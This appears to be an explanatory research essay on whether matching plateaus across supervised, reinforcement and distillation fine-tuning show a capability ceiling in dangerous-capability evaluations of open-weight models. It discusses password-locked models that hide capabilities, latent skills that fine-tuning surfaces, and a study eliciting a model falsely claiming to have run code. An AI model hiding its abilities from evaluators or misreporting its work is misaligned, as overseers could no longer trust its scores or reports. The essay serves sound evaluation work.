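# Agreement across supervised, reinforcement and distillation fine-tuning as evidence of a capability ceiling

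## What is claimed when three kinds of fine-tuning reach the same score

In dangerous fields, such as biological weapons or computer intrusion, evaluators want to know the most an AI model can do, because its answers to ordinary users reveal little about what a determined attacker could get from it. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone may download their trained parameters (the weights) and train them further, and the developer cannot take the weights back. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for the governance organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore hold that developers should assess such a model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract from it through fine-tuning, meaning further training towards a narrower goal. Few developers have published such tests. *Open Technical Problems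 in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) names only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with reported results from adversarial fine-tuning before release.

Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes three copies of the same model, one on worked examples, one against a reward, and one on the outputs of a stronger model. On a test of computer intrusion, they score 41, 43 and 42 per cent respectively, and further training changes none of the scores. The claim that the model can do no more than about 42 per cent could mean several things, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

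### The methods and the score

All the runs start from the base model, which here means the model as it stands before the fine-tuning under study. (Elsewhere the term often means a model with no training in following instructions. An evaluator's base model may have had plenty.)

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers, called demonstrations. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and therefore a probability p(y | x) to a whole answer y given a task x. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss −log p(y | x), which makes the demonstrated answer more likely.

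Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own scored attempts instead of demonstrations, making the better-scored attempts more likely. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) used a simple form of RL called expert iteration. The model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, repeating this cycle 50 times. Researchers using RL don't need to know how to do the task if they can recognise success, but the model must sometimes succeed, or training has nothing to reinforce.

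Distillation trains a student model using a stronger teacher model. In the off-policy form, the teacher writes answers and the student learns to imitate them, so this is SFT on model-written answers. In the on-policy form, the student writes the answers and learns from the teacher's scores for them, such as the probability the teacher assigns to each token.

Every score also depends on the grader and the scaffold. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether an answer counts as correct, in training or testing. The scaffold is the set of tools, prompts, time limits and control code through which the model works on a task.

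Evaluators also have to choose how many attempts to allow. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An average over many tasks can hide large differences between models. If one model always solves a tenth of the tasks and never solves the rest, and another has a one-in-ten chance of solving any task on each attempt, both have a pass@1 of 10 per cent. With ten attempts per task, the first still scores 10 per cent, while the second scores about 65 per cent.

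### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

Greenblatt and colleagues define capability informally because they know of no rigorous definition. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, and a prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the skill itself. In their example of translating single words from French, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator but not to paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt. If a suitable prompt exists but the evaluator does not know it, the capability is hidden from that evaluator.

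On this definition, one good prompt is enough to prove that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts can prove that it lacks it, because an untried prompt may do better. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note numerous cases in which people drew previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

A stricter definition makes the problem easier to manage but doesn't remove it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance over a distribution of tasks and a distribution of prompts is significantly above a baseline and robust to small changes in wording. An evaluator can then estimate from a sample whether the capability is absent. But someone has to choose the distribution of prompts, and an attacker can choose a different one.

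Greenblatt and colleagues point out a further gap for open-weight models. Possession in their sense covers what a person could exploit by sending prompts to a hosted model, but not what someone with access to the weights could easily bring out by fine-tuning.

### A ceiling needs a budget

Fine-tuning turns a question about prompts into one about resources. With enough data and computing power an outsider could train nearly anything into a set of weights, if need be by overwriting them entirely. "The best this model can do" therefore has no definite value until someone says what the outsider has to work with. The capability ceiling is the best performance a given model can reach on a task within a stated budget of further training, data, tools and attempts. If S(a) is the expected score after procedure a, and B is the budget, then

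C(B) = the maximum of S(a) over all procedures a that fit within B.

A larger budget can raise C(B) but never lower it. Every completed run gives a lower bound on C(B), since S(a) ≤ C(B). The evaluator's three runs therefore give three lower bounds, and their closeness does not make any of them an upper bound. The headroom is the gap between the best score so far and C(B), and the runs do not measure it directly.

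The budget should include the number of attempts as well as training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the model's probability of solving each one under a computational budget, with one threshold near zero for statistical impossibility and a higher one for reliable solvability. Many tasks fall between the two. A task that the model solves once in a thousand tries is nearly out of reach with ten attempts (a 1 per cent chance of success) but within reach with two thousand (86 per cent).

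Tse and colleagues describe four types of actor whose resources can set the budget for a test. Ordinary users do not modify weights and rely on published jailbreaks. Skilled developers have a single computing node and public fine-tuning tools. Professional teams can do full fine-tuning and engineer agents. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to a model developer's. But a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for ordinary users to download, so a typical user's budget is the wrong one for testing an open-weight release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an evaluation of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong RL skills and perhaps seven figures of US dollars in computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

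Tse and colleagues also write that simulated attacks on the weights give tighter upper bounds on worst-case behaviour than ordinary prompting does. This is true only if the simulated attacker is at least as capable as the real ones. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* assesses that condition by comparing labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches the likely pool of lone terrorists, but no team can match "the entirety of the ML research community". For a model on a developer's own servers, the essay proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve and responding if the results worsen. The developer of an open-weight model can also repeat the evaluation but cannot withdraw the model after release, so the budget should allow for methods that attackers are likely to have later.

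### What "the model can do no more" might mean

The weakest reading, which we call the prompting claim, is that no prompt can raise the model's score without a change to its weights. On this reading, the model does not possess the missing capability in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense.

The attacker claim is that nobody with a stated budget can train more capability into the model. This claim is about C(B), and developers usually need it when deciding whether to release open weights.

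The architecture claim is that no network with this design could do better, whatever its starting weights or training data. If true, it would settle the other two claims. But fine-tuning from one base model provides almost no evidence about it, because every run stays near a single set of weights. An evaluator rarely needs the architecture claim and should avoid implying it accidentally with a phrase such as "the limit of a model this size".

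Either the prompting claim or the attacker claim can be true without the other. Training may add a skill that no prompt could have brought out, or a very effective prompt may exist that no attacker within the budget would find.

### Revealing a skill and teaching one

When fine-tuning raises a score, it may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that both cases can start from identical scores and show rising accuracy as the training data grow, so the score alone is not enough to distinguish them.

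The prompting claim depends on whether fine-tuning revealed a skill or taught it. If fine-tuning raised the model's score from 20 to 42 per cent by revealing a skill, the original weights could already do better than 20 per cent, and a better prompt might have shown it. If fine-tuning taught the skill, 20 per cent could still have been the best score prompting would give.

The attacker claim is the same whether fine-tuning surfaced a latent capability or taught a new one, because either way someone who wants a tool for breaking into computers now has one that scores 42 per cent. But Donoway and colleagues observe that a latent capability may need very little data and compute to surface, which puts it within reach of people with few resources, whereas the barrier to a capability that has to be taught is higher and more predictable. The distinction helps an evaluator decide which budgets are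 large enough, but it has no further use once the budget is fixed.

Their proposed measure, excess description length (EDL), puts a number on how much a model had to learn. Present n training examples in order, record the model's loss on each one just before it trains on that example, and add up the losses. Then subtract n times the final model's average loss on fresh test examples:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*).

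Here θᵢ₋₁ is the weights before example i, ℓ is the loss on that example, and θ* is the final weights. The result, in bits or a similar unit, is the information the model took from the examples that also helps with new ones. Random labels give an EDL of about zero because memorising them doesn't help with new examples.

Two toy models show why revealing a capability can take fewer examples than teaching one. In the first, the model already has several possible interpretations of a task, and one example may rule out all but one of them. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", it might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single demonstration shows which kind of answer the evaluator wants. In the second, teaching a task with n separate parts is like collecting a set of coupons at random, so the model needs about n log n examples to see every part.

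Experiments on trained models also support this. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance gap under study. *Bits That Count* reports that a few bits in a single example could in many cases unlock a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used this difference in how much training a behaviour needs as a test. They took Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, and trained a random 5 per cent of the parameters in a small add-on to its weights. One target behaviour was falsely claiming to have run code. Before training, the model did not do this on the researchers' own test prompts, although an earlier large-scale search had found prompts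 that triggered it. Training 5 per cent of the parameters produced 64 per cent of the score reached with full training. On two behaviours that the same search had failed to find, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, the model scored zero. When all the parameters were trained, this difference between the behaviours disappeared.

The study covers behaviours the models were known to be capable of, so its findings may not apply to difficult skills. If they do, the evaluator faces a conflict, because the attacker claim requires full-strength fine-tuning runs, and those runs are the least useful for showing whether the model had a skill from the start.

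### The inference and its rivals

Arguments that a system is safe because it is too weak to do harm go by the name of inability arguments. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes among their supporting claims that the system fails at suitable test tasks even after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning reliably elicits capability on those tasks. Agreement between methods is meant to support the claim of reliability. Written out, the inference runs as follows:

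1. SFT, RL and distillation, applied to the same base model within budget B, each levelled off near score s.
2. If there were substantial headroom within B, each method would have had a good chance of finding some of it.
3. The methods fail for largely unrelated reasons, so they would seldom all miss the same headroom.
4. Therefore the capability ceiling under B is close to s.

Premise 1 is an observation, and premise 2 concerns the quality of each method on its own. Premise 3 makes three runs stronger evidence than one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls the ways such an argument can fail "defeaters", and premise 3 has three obvious ones.

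The three methods may share their data. If the demonstrations, the RL tasks and the questions put to the teacher all come from one collection of exercises that never calls for some skill, none of the runs will train that skill. Shared habits in the data can also limit the runs. Redwood Research notes that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did, so human demonstrations could train a model away from a way of working that suits it.

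The three methods may also share a reward, if the grader that scores the RL attempts also selected the demonstrations and filtered the teacher's answers. If that grader rejects a certain kind of correct solution, every run trains the model to avoid that kind, and a test that uses the same grader will not reveal the problem.

Finally, the three methods share a base model, and a limitation of that model may both explain their agreement and set a real ceiling. Suppose the developer removed most virology from the original training text. An evaluator with a few thousand examples might then see SFT, RL and distillation all stall at the same score because the model lacks the background knowledge. If nothing else within the evaluator's resources can supply that knowledge, the score is a real ceiling for anyone limited to the same resources. An attacker with enough resources to gather the missing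 literature and train on it at length may score well above it. For a report about this better-resourced attacker, the shared base model is a common cause that made all three methods miss the same headroom. Gaps in the data and faults in the grader differ because an attacker may be able to correct them with no more resources than the evaluator used.

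## How much weight agreement can carry

Scientists tend to trust a result more when several different methods produce it, and philosophers of science call such a result robust. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) explains this trust with a calculation from reliability engineering. If a conclusion has m lines of support, each failing independently with probability p, they all fail together with probability pᵐ. If three fine-tuning methods each missed existing headroom 40 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would miss it only 6.4 per cent of the time.

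If whatever makes one method fail also makes the other two fail, however, all three miss the headroom 40 per cent of the time, and the two extra runs add no evidence. Wimsatt calls the mistake of assuming independence where there is none "illusory robustness". Most real comparisons probably lie between these extremes, and Bayes' rule shows how quickly the evidence weakens as the methods' failures become more correlated.

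### A worked example

Let H be the hypothesis that the capability ceiling lies close to the score where the runs stopped, and ¬H the hypothesis that substantial headroom remains within the same budget. A run reaches a plateau when further training no longer raises its score. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

posterior odds of H = prior odds of H × P(plateau | H) / P(plateau | ¬H).

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. As an invented example, suppose the evaluator starts with a probability of 0.5 for H. If H is true, a run reaches a plateau with probability 0.9. If there is headroom, each method still misses it and reaches a plateau with probability 0.4.

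One plateau gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, which raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.69. If the methods miss headroom independently, three plateaus give a ratio of 0.9/0.064 = 14.1, which raises it to 0.93.

Now suppose that a shared blind spot defeats all three methods with probability 0.3. To keep each method's own miss rate at 0.4, its miss rate without the blind spot has to be q, where 0.3 + 0.7q = 0.4, so q = 1/7. The probability that all three miss the headroom is then

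0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ = 0.302.

The likelihood ratio falls to 2.98 and the probability of H to 0.75. Each method is as good as before, so an evaluator testing them one at a time would notice no difference.

| Probability of a shared blind spot | Probability that all three miss | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 14.1 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 0.133 | 6.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 0.213 | 4.24 | 0.81 |
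| 0.3 | 0.302 | 2.98 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 2.25 | 0.69 |

If the probability of a shared blind spot is 0.3, the later runs were likely to agree whether or not there was a ceiling. Given headroom, the first run has a 0.40 chance of plateauing, the second has a 0.79 chance if the first plateaued, and the third has a 0.96 chance if the first two did. Adding more methods with the same blind spot adds little evidence, because the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 0.9/0.3 = 3.

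For simplicity, the example uses 0.9 as the probability under a ceiling both that one run plateaus and that all three do, which assumes that a real ceiling stops either all the runs or none. If the runs plateaued independently under a ceiling, the joint probability would be 0.9³ = 0.729. The probability of H would then be 0.92 without a blind spot and 0.71 with one, so the gap remains. The example also ignores whether the three models solved the same tasks, which is separate evidence.

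### What independence means

People who stress how different SFT, RL and distillation are have one kind of independence in mind, and the calculation needs another. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, separate the two. Lines of evidence are *ontically* independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. They are *conditionally probabilistically* independent if each supports H and, once we know whether H is true, one result tells us nothing more about the other:

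P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H), and the same with ¬H in place of H.

An evaluator can multiply the likelihood ratios if these equations hold, but a difference in training methods is not enough to justify doing so. With a shared blind spot, the equation for ¬H fails because the probability of three plateaus is 0.302 instead of 0.064.

Stegenga and Menon use a murder mystery to show how much the two kinds can differ. Half the suspects live in La Jolla. Of these, 60 per cent have blond hair and 60 per cent have type A blood, against 40 per cent for each trait among the other suspects. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood, and each clue alone makes it more likely that the murderer lives in La Jolla. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, against 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability of a La Jolla murderer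 from 50 to 33 per cent. This can happen even if the laboratory tests for hair and blood have nothing in common.

The authors admit that the case is contrived, and three plateaus are unlikely to count against a ceiling in this way. A more realistic worry is what they call an inferential bottleneck, a doubtful step on which every line of evidence depends. In the 1950s and 1960s, for example, biologists reported a structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, after seeing it with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists later concluded that it was an artefact, and the observations had relied on the same technique for preparing samples.

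A conclusion can be true even if all the evidence for it passes through one bottleneck. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty offered six kinds of evidence that the substance passing inherited traits between bacteria was DNA. All six came from the same purified extract, and critics objected that it might contain up to 5 per cent protein, too little for the chemical tests of the time to detect. Biologists now accept that the substance was DNA. Similarly, an evaluator who finds a fault common to three fine-tuning runs has lost much of the evidence for a ceiling but has not yet shown that the model can do better.

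Not every element that the methods share matters. Stegenga and Menon doubt that any two methods rest on entirely separate theories, and they count a shared assumption as a problem only if it is open to question. Three fine-tuning runs might use the same make of processor, for example, but this would matter only if an evaluator had some reason to suspect that the processor makes the model look less capable than it is.

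Experts can overlook a bottleneck for years. Wimsatt's main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms. Almost all of twelve mathematical models predicted that it would rarely matter. The biologist Michael Wade then found in experiments on flour beetles that it could overwhelm opposing selection on individuals. He went back to the models and found five unrealistic assumptions, each of which weakened group selection on its own. Every model made at least three of them, and five models made all five. Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so Wimsatt blamed shared habits of simplification instead of a wish to reach the result. Separate teams with different motives would not have been enough to prevent this.

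### Repeating a method or changing it

Agreement among three different methods isn't always stronger evidence than agreement among three runs of one. Hartmann and Bovens (2001; see also their book *Bayesian Epistemology*, 2003) found that a hypothesis can gain more support from one instrument than from several independent ones. In their model, an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random answers, so repeated positive results from one instrument are also evidence that it isn't random.

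Suppose each instrument has a 10 per cent chance of being reliable and otherwise gives a positive result a fifth of the time, whatever the truth. Two positive results from the same instrument then give a likelihood ratio of 3.8, while one positive result from each of two instruments gives 2.4.

Weak fine-tuning, however, usually errs systematically, towards a plateau, and a second run may err in the same way. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modelled unreliable sources as systematically biased. This restored the advantage of variety when he compared full independence with full dependence, but intermediate degrees of independence brought new difficulties. *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out that in both models an unreliable instrument provides no relevant information. Its own model includes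 partially biased instruments, which seem closer to a fine-tuning method that finds only some of the headroom. Repeating a run is therefore a sensible check for an unlucky random seed, but checking for bias requires changing the method or its inputs.

### Ruling out a named rival

Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), doubts that scientists are looking for independence. His main example starts with the botanist Robert Brown, who in 1827 saw pollen grains jiggling in water. Brown tried other kinds of pollen and then inorganic powders, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and saw the same motion each time. By the standards of probabilistic independence, these experiments had poor variety, because they were alike in most respects and anyone who had seen several kinds of pollen move would have expected the next kind to move too.

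On Schupbach's account, each of these experiments was useful because it removed a rival explanation. Testing other pollens ruled out the unusual shape of Brown's first grains as the cause, and testing mineral dust ruled out a life force in organic matter. A new method adds useful variety if we would expect the same result again under H but a different one under a particular rival. When H and the rival exclude each other, how much the new result increases support for H depends on how plausible the rival was to begin with and how well it fitted the earlier results.

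In the worked example, with the shared blind spot at 0.3, three plateaus leave a probability of about 75 per cent for a ceiling, 25 per cent for headroom hidden by the blind spot, and 0.2 per cent for headroom that all three methods missed separately. If the blind spot comes from a common set of training exercises, a fourth plateau from a new method that uses those exercises raises the probability of a ceiling from 0.749 to 0.750. An evaluator could instead repeat one of the old methods on new exercises. If the old exercises were to blame and this would break the plateau four times in five, a plateau that holds raises the probability of a ceiling to about 0.94.

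Schupbach disagrees with Stegenga and Menon about what this implies for independence. He argues that the ¬H equation generally fails in real science because, even if H is false, some other explanation may link the results, as a life force would have linked Brown's observations of different pollens. Stegenga and Menon reply that their conditions together guarantee that a further piece of evidence adds support, even if one equation alone doesn't. They agree with Schupbach that this support is much weaker than people usually claim for robust results, and they concede that experimenters can seldom know whether the conditions hold.

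Schupbach's approach is the easier one to apply to a ceiling claim, because it requires a test against a particular rival explanation rather than proof that no unknown link exists. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the approach's limits when the agreement is between theoretical models. Fine-tuning runs are closer to Brown's experiments, but in both cases researchers can test only against rivals that somebody has thought of. Nobody had named the five assumptions about group selection, for example, until Wade looked for them.

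### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Software engineers have an unusually direct way to test whether people who work separately make different mistakes. In N-version programming, several people write programs from the same specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. Some engineers also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and treating the output as correct wherever they agreed. That saves the labour of working out the right answers, but it relies on the programs rarely making the same mistake.

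Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a common test would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million further cases and compared their outputs with those of a well-tested reference program.

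Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 per cent of the time. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to about 127 cases in which two or more programs failed together. There were 1,255, roughly 100 standard deviations more than expected. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Common teaching doesn't explain the result, since in a preliminary analysis every common fault involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed in all of those cases, although less than one shared failure would be expected if the programs failed independently. The same fault could also cause more failures in one program than in another. Two programmers, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180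 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and the other only 37, all of them among the 231. Two fine-tuning runs with somewhat different scores may likewise share a fault.

Agreement between the programs still made a correct answer more likely. According to figures Knight and Leveson published later, the average program failed in 0.07 per cent of cases and the average three-program majority in 0.004 per cent. If the programs had failed independently, the majority would have failed in about 0.0001 per cent of cases.

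The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the experiment's result on a small problem, casual classroom methods and weak testing. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Avizienis's group had produced six versions of a flight-control program and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, as many of theirs had, and that the group had not reported a test of whether failures coincided more often than by chance.

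Their reply is partisan, but it also cites a NASA-led study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, that is harder for the critics to dismiss. Its development process was close to the one they recommended, and one of them, John Kelly, took part. The researchers ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and, by Knight and Leveson's account, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

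Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for the problem they set, and said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. Their experiment does not estimate how often SFT, RL and distillation fail together, but it does show that separate authors and high individual quality do not guarantee independence. Fine-tuning evaluators are also less able to check for independence. Knight and Leveson had a million cases and a trusted set of answers, while an evaluator may have three runs and no independent knowledge of the ceiling.

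### List what the methods share

Before interpreting the agreement, an evaluator should list everything the methods have in common. Besides the training tasks, the grader and the base model, the list should include less obvious items such as the limit on answer length, the rule for stopping a run, the people who chose the settings, and any teacher model whose errors may match the student's. For each item, the evaluator should note how likely it is to produce this plateau if headroom exists, and which run would give a different result if that item were the cause. The evaluator can drop items that nobody has reason to suspect.

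It is best to list possible shared blind spots before the scores come in, when there is no agreement yet to defend. Knight and Leveson also asked their programmers which parts of the problem had been hardest, and the answers were surprisingly similar. The people running the three kinds of fine-tuning can answer the same question separately, and if they all name the same tasks, the evaluator has a candidate for the list. Until somebody has tested the serious candidates, three matching plateaus may be little stronger evidence of a capability ceiling than one.

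## How each kind of fine-tuning can fall short

Each method's training objective determines what a model can learn from it, so evaluators can partly judge before training whether all three methods would miss the same headroom.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT minimises the average loss on a set of demonstrations D:

L_SFT(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)], with tasks x and answers y drawn from D.

The supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives every answer the same probability as the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator solves 60 per cent of the tasks, a perfect imitator that samples its answers also solves 60 per cent. A real model may do somewhat better, because scattered mistakes are hard to imitate, but the objective does not reward this. Adding more demonstrations of the same quality brings the model closer to the demonstrator's level, which may be well below the best the model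 can do.

SFT can fall short even with skilled demonstrators, because it cannot teach a strategy that none of them shows. Redwood Research argues that the best strategies for a model may be hard for people to guess, such as using the scoring function frequently on RE-Bench. Evaluators can partly compensate by taking more time, for example by having a person spend a week on an action that an AI agent produces in five minutes. But this is expensive, and a handful of demonstrations may be too few to bring out the skill.

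### Reinforcement learning

RL maximises the expected reward of the model's own answers:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from p_θ(· | x).

Reinforcement fine-tuning often gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. The model can therefore surpass every demonstrator, but only by building on correct answers it has already produced by chance.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RL algorithm, makes this limit easy to see. The model attempts each task G times, and the algorithm compares the reward of each attempt with the group's average:

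Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same for three other algorithms, and *VeriGate* (2026) adds that a group of failed attempts can do harm, because the weights are then changed only by the usual penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model, which can lead to drift or unlearning on hard tasks.

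If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. At a success rate of 0.001 and 16 attempts per task, that is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4 per cent. In one pass over 1,000 such tasks, only about 16 would give the model anything to learn from. An evaluator would need 693 attempts per task for an even chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.05, the share of 16-attempt groups with no success falls to 44 per cent.

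When every attempt in a group succeeds, the rewards don't differ either, as *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) points out. An RL run can therefore level off because its training tasks have split into those the model always solves and those it never solves. Across training checkpoints of two GRPO variants, the paper found that relative test performance tended to be lower when the share of never-solved problems was larger (a correlation of −0.86).

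The share of hard tasks can be large. *GHPO* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, failed 52 per cent of about 900,000 competition-level mathematics problems, and predicts that over half the collection would yield no reward in training. The true share depends on the number of attempts, since a model that fails a problem once may solve it on the tenth try.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that their model never solved before training. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct a description of a star-shaped graph, with ten paths of ten nodes each leading out from the centre, and asked for the path to a given end point. Ordinary RL scored zero, as expected, and so did three methods that should help when rewards are scarce: two that score individual steps and one that encourages at least one success among several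 attempts. All four methods solved a small version of the task, which the model could already solve about 20 per cent of the time before training.

The remedies failed because most of them still needed the model to succeed sometimes. For example, one step-scoring method values each step by having the model finish the answer from there several times. If every completion fails, all the steps look equally worthless. The other step-scoring method can use a more capable model for the completions. This produced a signal on at least half of the steps, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters, perhaps because the two models worked too differently.

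Prakash and Buvanesh then kept the algorithm the same and changed the data. When graphs with five paths of five nodes made up half of the training set, the model learned to solve the hard graphs too, with about 85 per cent accuracy. An evaluator who had trained only on the hard graphs would have seen four matching scores of zero and underestimated the achievable accuracy by about 85 points.

Other easy graphs didn't help. With two paths of five nodes, the model learned to check only two branches, and with five paths of two nodes it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases the training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model had learned only the easy half of the data. The experiment used one small model and one puzzle, but it shows that the choice of tasks can cause a flat training curve.

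Partial credit can also get training started. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Qwen3-4B-Instruct made no progress on a set of programming tasks when it was rewarded only for programs that passed every test. After a warm-up phase that rewarded the fraction of tests passed, the model still solved fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks, but this was enough for the all-or-nothing reward to work. By the end, pass@k had risen by nearly 100 percentage points.

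### Distillation

Off-policy distillation has the same objective as SFT, with the teacher as the demonstrator:

L_off(θ) = −E[log p_θ(y | x)], with y drawn from the teacher's distribution p_T(· | x).

The limits are therefore the same too. If the evaluator's SFT demonstrations also come from a model, the "three methods" may be only two.

On-policy distillation works through the student's own answers, moving its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's. The usual measure of the distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v)/Q(v)), summed over the possible tokens v. The objective is

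L_on(θ) = E[Σₜ D(p_θ(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ p_T(· | x, y₍<t₎))], with y drawn from p_θ(· | x),

where y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before token t. The method resembles RL in that the student learns only from situations that its own attempts reach. Unlike RL with a pass/fail reward, it provides a signal at every token, even when the whole attempt fails.

That signal can be very weak where the student knows least, because this form of the divergence weights each token by the student's own probability. Suppose the teacher gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the student gives it 0.001, and both give the rest to one wrong token. Differentiating the objective gives an upward push of about 0.011 on the correct token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). Imitating the teacher's answers gives a push of 0.989, about 86 times as strong.

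*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) tested whether distillation can teach a student model new facts and a new skill. The facts were random tables that mapped pairs of digits to a digit, so a model could only memorise them. The skill was combining known facts in branching calculations. Tang and Yang trained one teacher on new facts and another on branching calculations, then distilled each into a student that had neither. Averaged over four small models, students of the teacher trained on calculations solved 79 per cent of calculations with a structure they had never seen, compared with under 1 per cent for a control. Students of the teacher trained on facts got only 13 per cent of the new facts right, or 16 per cent when allowed 32 attempts per question.

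Reversing the divergence, so that it was weighted by the teacher's probabilities, raised accuracy on new facts from 11 to 54 per cent in one model and from 33 to 94 per cent in another. The results were almost the same whether the student or the teacher had written the answers. The students could therefore learn the facts, although their scores under the usual objective had not shown it.

Tang and Yang found a similar pattern on real questions. A teacher that scored 85 per cent on 809 questions about events in 2026 left its student at 10 per cent, slightly below the student's starting score. A mathematics teacher that scored 44 per cent raised its student from 17 to 24 per cent, so even the skill transferred only in part. Evaluators should therefore expect this form of distillation to level off early in a field such as virology, where much of the difficulty may lie in knowing facts.

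Distilling from a higher-scoring teacher doesn't always produce a better student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) separately distilled two teachers into a small model that RL had made good at mathematics. One teacher was the same model before its RL training, and the other was a larger model from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student. Both runs returned the student to about its level before RL. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compared four teachers for one student and found that the highest-scoring teacher was the least effective.

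Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and must offer something the student has not already seen in training. In two model families, a teacher with extra RL improved the student much more than a teacher from the student's own training pipeline. An evaluator who makes the natural choice of the next larger model in the same series may therefore have picked a teacher with little to add. Some failing runs recovered when the researchers first trained the student on the teacher's written answers.

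On-policy distillation may also be weakest on the tasks that matter most for measuring headroom. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports that it works well when most of the student's attempts are correct but can fail when training concentrates on problems where the student already makes mistakes. If the student's partial answer contains an error, the teacher's probabilities describe how to continue from that error, so the student can match them more closely without becoming more accurate. Li and colleagues also found that the teacher's signal gets worse as an answer goes on, which is a concern for long tasks such as computer intrusion.

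Distillation can reveal room for improvement that RL does not. Tang and Yang cite a report by Qwen3's developers in which on-policy distillation raised pass@64 on mathematics, while RL from the same starting point left it unchanged. They also cite studies that found the opposite, in which undistilled models caught up with distilled ones when given enough attempts.

### Password-locked models

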